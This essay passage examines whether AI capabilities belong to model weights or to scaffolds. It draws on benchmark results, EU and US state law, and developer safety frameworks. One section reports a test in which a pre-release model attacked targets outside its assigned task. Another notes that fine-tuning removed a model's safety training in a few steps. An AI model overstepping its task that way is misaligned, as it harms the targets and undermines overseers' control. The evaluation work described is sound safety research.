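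Lewis's example of Willie, a weakling whose big brother protects him, can support either side. Willie is an easy target without his brother, and a bully has nobody to provoke without Willie, so by the smallest-system test the pair is dangerous to mess with. But swapping the parts favours the brother. If he would protect any sibling, replacing Willie with another weakling would leave the danger unchanged, while replacing the brother with one would remove it.

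The swap gives a less clear answer if the brother is loyal only to Willie, because replacing either of them removes the danger and it is hard to say which one contributes more. Researchers can run similar swaps on AI systems by keeping the model and changing the scaffold, or keeping the scaffold and changing the model.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest case so far is from September 2026 and involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

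ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

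| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

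The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison because models from different companies get the same interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it. ARC Prize's testing policy is to report the two results separately and label each.

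OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared that figure with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%. This is still a large improvement, and it is hard to explain without a difference between the models.

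The Standard harness isn't neutral in every sense, though. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official harness of the time handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the complaint is reasonable, because a test that makes players forget their plan after every move probably doesn't measure how well they play.

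These results are compatible with the view that capabilities are intrinsic to the weights, since any exact copy of Astra's weights would also be disposed to score about 63% with the Standard harness and nearly 100% with the adapter. The adapter also contains no information about the games, so the solutions can't come from it. It gives the model better memory, but the model has to produce the useful information stored there.

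Barack and Jaegle's test is hard to apply to these results, because a bulb either lights or doesn't, whereas Astra still gets a respectable score without the adapter. If 50% counts as being able to play these games, the smallest system that can play them has only the Standard harness. If 90% counts, it needs the adapter. Their further condition adds another problem, because it would leave retained reasoning and compaction out of the system, as it does oxygen, on the grounds that they help with many types of long task. Yet they made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort.

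### Scaffolds that carry the answers, and scaffolds that models write

Other scaffolds contain a lot of knowledge about the task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness presumably supplied much of the system's information about the familiar game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, accordingly excludes task-specific harnesses from the official leaderboard and lists them on a separate one.

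The same paper predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will move behind the interface through which companies sell their models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a method that outsiders wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally and in 2024 sold the result as a model, o1. So a contribution can belong to the scaffold one year and to the weights a few years later. Harding and Sharadin's rule counts whatever evaluators hold fixed as part of the model, so the boundary would move as evaluators' practice changed.

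A model can also write its own harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, gave each model a fixed set of coding tools and had it build a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3. The model played five development games through this harness and then revised all of the code twice. Results across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly the maximum, and revisions did not always preserve good performance from the previous stage.

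Barack and Jaegle would compare this to beavers, which build the dams they depend on. They say an agent always changes its context from within some context, which here included the coding tools. One could reply that the disposition to build a good harness belongs to the weights, as a disposition to learn does. Both points seem right, but the second is more useful for predicting what a copy of the weights will do elsewhere, provided the new owner supplies ordinary coding tools.

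ARC Prize had to make a similar decision about Astra. In one experiment where Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one of the games, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

### How much money counts

A scaffold usually also limits spending. Epoch AI, a research institute, applies such a limit when it tests models on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two, and the other four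 resolved none.

They then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different scaffolds, and the total rose to five. The compute for all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) still gives Astra's score as the 3% from the official run, because the extra attempts didn't follow the fixed protocol. The extra attempts also can't show how much of the gain came from the larger budgets, because the scaffolds changed too.

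An accident in the official run separates the two more cleanly. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the software metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had really spent $545 to $572. In one of the attempts, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed around 1931, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and did not count it. So the same weights in the same run, with the same scaffold, solved two problems at a limit of $300 and three at a limit of about $550. (The recalculation is imperfect, because Astra had paced its work by a meter that showed more money left than it should have.)

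Smaller spending limits would also have changed the results. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. Only two of the six would have succeeded with a limit of $100, and four with a limit of $200, so Astra's success rate on the problem depends on how much it is allowed to spend. More money doesn't always help, though. Epoch tried 56 of the remaining conjectures between two and five times each, and Astra solved none of them.

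A claim about what a model can do should therefore state a budget as well as a prompt and a number of attempts. Readers often can't find out the budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by the end of October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch had said in September that the companies behind the most impressive results have disclosed little about how they got them.

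### Crossing models with scaffolds

With only one model and two scaffolds, nobody can tell whether the better scaffold would help other models as much. A crossed design answers this by running every model with every scaffold, ideally several times each. Researchers can then split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

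The model effect is how far a model's average across all the scaffolds lies above or below the overall average, and the scaffold effect is the same measure for a scaffold's average across all the models. The interaction is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. It is large when a scaffold suits some models much better than others. Each part's contribution to the total variation is the sum of its squares.

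The numbers in these two cases are invented:

| Case | Model | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | A | 40% | 60% |
| No interaction | B | 60% | 80% |
| Large interaction | A | 20% | 80% |
| Large interaction | B | 60% | 40% |

In the case where model and scaffold don't interact, model B beats model A by 20 points with either scaffold, and the elaborate scaffold adds 20 points to either model. Everybody can agree that half the variation is due to the model and half to the scaffold.

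In the other case, both models average 50%, so the model effect is zero. The scaffold accounts for 20% of the variation and the interaction for 80%. The choice of model still matters, because B is 40 points better with the plain scaffold and A is 40 points better with the elaborate one. The effect of switching models depends on the scaffold, and the average effect describes neither scaffold. In the extreme case, such as two keys that each open only their own lock, the interaction accounts for all the variation, and neither key is better overall.

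In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran this kind of experiment on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials. They paired each of five open-weight models with each of five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran every pair three times on each task, for a total of 8,025 runs. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. No harness was best for every model and task.

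Wang and colleagues chose to call that quarter "the harness share". The interaction belongs as much to the model as to the harness, so they could just as legitimately have added it to the model's share. The share also depends on which models are in the experiment. All five are of moderate size, and adding a much stronger one would probably have increased the model's share, even with the other five and the harnesses unchanged.

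The harnesses usually differed more in how often the model gave any answer than in how well it did on the questions it answered with every harness. This suggests that much of the effect came from getting the model to finish, which sounds more like elicitation than adding a skill. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 on questions about long patient histories, for example, ranged from 49% with one harness to 77% with Codex. But on tasks in hospital web portals, it scored between 1% and 4% with three harnesses. A better harness may not help much if the model can hardly do the task at all.

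*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines public results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. For models entered with more than one scaffold, the median gap between a model's best and worst results was 15.6 percentage points. When the scaffold was fixed and the model varied, the median gap was 12.0 points. Repeat entries of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and later improvements to the scaffolds explain part of these gaps, but not most.

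The paper also found that a model effect plus a scaffold effect, with no interaction between them, closely fitted the scores (R² of 0.989, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is weak evidence that model and scaffold contribute separately, because the analysis covered only 20 pairs, drawn from 10 scaffolds and 7 models. Fitting them takes 16 adjustable numbers, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The entrants also chose which pairs to submit, and they presumably avoided bad matches.

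Small experiments have the opposite problem, because chance can look like an interaction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) crosses three models with several scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 67% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task with two of the scaffolds and by three tasks with another. But Sonnet solved two more tasks when the researchers reran it in an identical set-up, so these leads are weak evidence that the models differ or that the scaffold changes the gap between them.

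A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a particular model and task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how safely models behave, found that the choice of scaffold explained only about 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Yet for DeepSeek, on one test of truthfulness, it made a difference of 47.5 percentage points. Someone who relied on the average when deploying DeepSeek for similar work would be badly misled.

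### What the score is for

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, think that how to treat the interaction between model and scaffold depends on what people want to know. A company choosing a product wants to know which model works well with which scaffold, so the test should measure the interaction. For someone ranking the models themselves, the interaction is error, because another scaffold could have changed the order.

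One analysis of 22 benchmarks estimated reliability separately for complete systems and for the underlying models. Reliability here is the proportion of the variation affecting a ranking that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked, from 0 to 1. For complete systems it was between 0.935 and 0.994, so the rankings would hardly change with new tasks of the same kind. For the underlying models it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, so on the worst benchmark about 85% of the variation affecting the models' ranking came from something other than lasting differences between them.

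Adding tasks to a benchmark cannot fix this. With more and more tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / n)

where V is the variance due to each source and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and evaluators use two scaffolds, the limit is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, however many tasks they add. With ten scaffolds it would be about 0.91. The nine benchmarks in the larger of their two collections had only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, so evaluators who want to compare the models would do better to test them with more scaffolds.

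## To what do laws and evaluation reports attribute capabilities?

People who rank models or buy products can choose the measure that suits them. Lawmakers have less freedom, because a law has to place duties on particular people, and whoever trains a model is often not the one who builds a product around it. The European Union regulates models and systems separately. California, New York and Illinois regulate models, but California and New York define a model in much the same words that the EU uses for a system.

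### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The only kind of model it defines is a general-purpose AI model, which must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and work as part of many different systems.

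According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs something more, such as a user interface, to become one. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents in its online guidance. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and it will count as a system because it usually has some kind of interface.

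The EU AI Act attributes capabilities to both models and systems. A general-purpose model has its range of abilities "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it doesn't matter whether customers download it or use it through an API. This fits the intrinsic view. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes", which attributes the capability to the whole system.

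However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. A file on a researcher's machine and an exact copy that the company sells can do the same tasks, but only the copy on sale meets the definition. The legal category is therefore extrinsic, like being legal tender, even if the abilities it mentions are intrinsic.

The distinction between models and systems determines which rules each company must follow. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool around another developer's model and writes instructions that make the tool reject good candidates. The company is the provider of the system, so it must follow the rules for recruitment systems, even though it never changed the model's weights. The developer must still follow the rules for models.

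### Capabilities measured against other models

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

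The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those "recorded" in "the most advanced" models, which makes them extrinsic. On a non-rigid reading, "the most advanced" models are whichever ones lead at the time, so a model can lose its high-impact capabilities when a competitor releases a better one, even though its weights haven't changed. On a rigid reading, they are the leading models of 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, and the developers of many unremarkable later models would also have the duties that come with high-impact capabilities. Because the definition refers to "recorded" capabilities, whether a model qualifies also depends on what evaluators have measured.

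In practice, the EU AI Act identifies high-impact capabilities mainly by training compute. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other steps that developers take to improve the model before release. This total measures how the weights were produced, so it can only be a rough guide to what they can do.

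The European Commission can also designate an individual model. *Recital 111* of the Act lists criteria such as the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The full list in Annex XIII also includes how readily the model can learn new tasks. So the Commission may consider what the weights can do now, what they could learn to do and what tools other people have connected to them.

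Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold, and sells it to a few customers without any tools. A year later, the developer connects the same weights to a web browser and a programming environment and signs up 20,000 businesses in the EU. The Commission now has much better grounds for designating the model, which would give the developer a new duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. On a strictly intrinsic view of capability, only the growth in customers could justify the designation, whereas on a relational view the tools matter as well.

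### Who answers for a modified model?

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become legally responsible for the result. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require the modification to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third as much compute as the original training as an indicator of such a change. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the figure without that qualification and says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

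If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a fine-tuner is 10²⁵. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, fine-tuners who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for one without.

Suppose two companies each fine-tune that model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, but only one knows the original model's training compute. That company is below its threshold of 10²⁵, while the other is above its threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Oddly, going by the indicator alone, only the less informed company becomes a provider, even if both end up with identical weights.

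The rule also depends on who does the training. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the threshold applies only to downstream companies, and the original provider's later changes always count as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a customer trained the model above for another 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the result would be a new model, but if the original developer did the same, it would still be the old one. Harding and Sharadin, who treat every fine-tuned version as another model, would count a new model in both cases. The legal rule makes more sense as a way of dividing responsibility than as an account of what a model is. A customer who becomes a provider has obligations only for the modification.

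Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues undid most of a model's safety training in six fine-tuning steps, using a negligible fraction of the original compute. If someone did the same to a model with systemic risk, a regulator who applied the underlying test could find that the risk had changed significantly and hold the fine-tuner responsible. If the regulator relied on the compute indicator instead, responsibility would stay with the original developer, who would have to foresee what others might do to the weights.

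Building a scaffold takes no training compute, so a company would never reach the threshold by doing so, however much its scaffold improved an existing model's ability to break into computers. It would be the provider of a system. The Act's rule for changes to systems, called "substantial modification", covers only changes that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. So the same change to identical systems can be a substantial modification for one provider but not for another that planned for it.

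These rules seem to remain in place after the EU's 2026 revisions. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the text of 27 July, which includes a provision on detecting bias inserted by an amending regulation. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists new Commission guidelines on transparency and draft guidelines on high-risk systems, but no guidelines on general-purpose models since July 2025.

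### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps fill the gap that scaffolds leave. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues led the work on the code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter is for models with systemic risk.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must consider the model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight as examples of capabilities, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias as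 examples of propensities.

In the Code, affordances are what a model's surroundings offer it, including access to tools and computing power, while in philosophy they are the uses that a thing makes possible. The drafters thus treat tools as separate from capabilities, whereas Annex XIII lists tools among the things to consider when evaluating a model's capabilities. The Code's division is clearer. If a developer connects unchanged weights to a laboratory robot, the capabilities in the Code's sense stay the same, but the developer has a new affordance to assess.

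The boundary between capabilities and propensities is less clear. BCLP's examples of propensities include a lack of reliable performance, but on Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that doesn't reliably succeed when it tries lacks the capability. The same test result could therefore go under either heading. This matters little if a developer assesses both, but it could hide a serious weakness if the developer reports only on capabilities.

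The Code calls for developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, and to test it with tools and scaffolding like those it will have in use. Testing the weights in isolation is therefore not enough. Developers have to anticipate scaffolding that other companies will build, even though those companies may have no duties as providers of the model.

### Three American state laws

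California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

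The three laws have nearly the same core definition. Each covers "frontier models", which are foundation models (models that developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

| Law | What it regulates | Compute threshold | Does later training count? | Who is responsible after a modification? |
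|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models and, separately, AI systems | 10²⁵ for presumed high-impact capabilities | Yes, before release | A modifier who changes the model significantly, for the modification only |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | 10²⁶ | Yes | A developer who used that much compute on the model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier models | 10²⁶ | Yes | The same as in California |
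| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | 10²⁶ | Yes | A developer who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same wording. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights, and another trains those weights for 5 × 10²⁵ more, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself, so on the plainest reading, neither is a frontier developer. A single company that did both stages would be one, even though the weights and capabilities would be the same.

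The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out the words about what the person "has used". Its threshold includes the original training run, so a regulator might be able to treat the second company as a frontier developer. Legislators may not have intended this small difference in wording.

New York's frontier AI law originally followed capabilities more closely in one respect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the first version also covered any model a developer had derived from a frontier model by distillation. The amendment removed this rule, along with a requirement that training cost over $100 million. A company that distils a frontier model into a much cheaper one may now fall outside the law, even though distillation is a good way to pass on capabilities.

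Legislators had reasons to prefer compute. California's law instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions, and to favour ones that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. Developers can't test a model's capabilities before training it. The legislature also acknowledged a drawback of this choice, which is that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

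### Is a harness part of a frontier model?

Once a model is over the threshold, all three laws require large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a frontier model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". This wording attributes the capabilities to the model, but California and New York define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A model in a harness fits that definition at least as well as a file of weights does.

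Other parts of the same laws fit a narrower meaning of "model". The laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for "combination with other software", which makes sense only if the model is less than the combination. They define a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model. They also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm.

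Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. This duty depends particularly on what "model" means. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's puzzle games rose from about 63% to nearly 100% with a different harness. A developer that released the same weights with such a harness might have to publish a new report if a model is a machine-based system, but not if a model is weights and architecture. Large developers mostly decide this for themselves, because the laws ask them to explain in their frameworks what counts as a substantial modification.

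Applying the exclusion for other software requires working out how much the model contributed to the harm. This is easy if another program breaks into a hospital's network and the model only translates the ransom note. It is harder if the model finds the way in but can do so only with a particular harness, since removing either one would have prevented the harm. The word "materially" sensibly avoids requiring a percentage, which can be meaningless when the model and harness interact. Anyone disputing a duty under these laws would still need evidence of how the same model performs in other harnesses and how weaker models perform in the same harness.

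### What developers say they test

The state laws leave large developers to set the capability thresholds, so what those developers test matters. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to estimate the full capability that a determined attacker could extract from a model. The framework calls for testing with the strongest available settings and scaffolds, and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. The tests also depend on the access that outsiders will have. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the framework calls for testing the model after further training.

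Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version fell short of the framework's "High" level. The framework would not have required that test for a model that customers could use only through an API and could not train.

In terms of the earlier formula, the framework makes E, the set of methods that count, depend on how a model is released. The same weights could stay below the threshold if OpenAI sold access to them and cross it if OpenAI published them. This is a relational view of capability, and a reasonable one for deciding on precautions. It also means that a statement that a model is "below High" no longer applies if the model is released differently or someone steals the weights.

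The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, was closer to the intrinsic view. Evaluators were to assume that attackers might find jailbreaks or steal the weights, and to test models without safety training that could hide dangerous capabilities. They were also to consider the scaffolding and further training available to realistic attackers, so even this policy wasn't concerned with the weights alone. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for models, but its evaluators equip a model with scaffolding to assess the systems that people are likely to build with it.

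All three developers attribute the capability to a model in their headings but test the model with something added. These practices are consistent because a threshold such as "could help a novice make a biological weapon" describes what a person can do with a model, so the tests have to include a plausible user.

### Which version earned the score?

A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, may combine results from several sets of weights. In Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos 5.1, for example, some scores come from an earlier version that had less safety training. Developers often call such a version "helpful-only". Testing it is a good way to estimate what a thief could do with the released weights, but only if a little more training could bring those weights to the same level. The experiments on retraining safety-trained models make this plausible but don't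 establish it for any new model.

Testing an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights that the developer saved during training) raises a different problem. Its score may be too low for the released model if later training added skills, or too high if later training damaged existing ones. Readers cannot detect either error if the table gives only the model's name.

Safeguards outside the weights need to be listed separately. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In some runs in a simulated environment, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

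An ordinary customer should expect different results from these, because the classifiers would normally intervene and the version tested was not the final one. But the results are good evidence about the risk if the classifiers fail, or if OpenAI gives a customer access without them. The Institute chose to remove an external mask, the classifiers, and leave the model's own training in place. Testing the released product would have measured the product, and would have made it hard to distinguish the classifiers' failures from the model's abilities.

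The results also combine capability and propensity. Nobody had asked for the attacks, so each one required both a readiness to go beyond the task and the skill to succeed. If Astra completes more such attacks than Sol, it may be more skilled, more likely to try, or both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model attempts an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in half of them, while another attempts it in 20% and always succeeds. Both complete it in 20% of runs. A company fixing the problem needs to know the attempt rate and the success rate separately, because training against unrequested attacks would help with both models, but the more skilled one would still be more dangerous if someone deliberately used it for an attack.

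### What makes a capability claim checkable

An outsider can check a claim only by repeating the test, or by inspecting enough of the record to see whether the result supports it. For that, a report has to state:

1. Which weights the evaluators tested, including whether they were the released ones, an earlier checkpoint or a version with fewer refusals. A cryptographic fingerprint of the file would let an auditor confirm this without publishing the weights.
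2. What ran them, including the inference software, the numerical precision and the sampling settings.
3. Which filters and classifiers were on, and how the evaluators scored refusals.
4. The prompts, tools and scaffold, and whether their designers had seen the test problems.
5. Any further training, with the amount of data and compute.
6. The limits on money, time and tokens, the number of attempts, and how the evaluators chose among the answers.
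7. The tasks, the standard for success, the number of runs and the spread of results.
8. The date, and the methods that the evaluators tried without success.

The last item matters most for claims that a model *cannot* do something, since nobody can try every method. For example, a report could say that four evaluators spent two weeks and $10,000 on these weights, list the methods they tried, and state that they never got above 30%. Another team could then repeat the work, or refute the claim by getting a higher score.

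Suppose the developer of the invented model reported that it "can solve 60% of the problems". A reader could not tell whether a filter was on, or that the score needed worked examples. The developer could make the claim checkable by reporting that the original weights, before safety training, solved 60 of the 100 problems on a single attempt each, with a certain five-example prompt, no tools and temperature 0. If another team reran this test and got 45, that would reveal something specific, such as a difference in the inference code or an error in the report. If a third team got 85 after further training, the original claim would still be true.

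The state laws require less. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and to say how much outsiders were involved, but it doesn't explicitly require them to identify the version they tested. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that tested only a filtered product could break this rule if it described the weights as harmless, but not if it labeled the results accurately.

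Developers will not publish every detail, because some are dangerous or commercially valuable. California's law allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, but requires developers to explain them and keep the unredacted documents for five years. In Illinois, the independent auditor will be able to see the unredacted documents. The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law, not rerun the evaluations, but the full record should show which version received each score. Illinois also requires summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will make claims from different developers easier to compare, provided the developers include the configuration along with the score.
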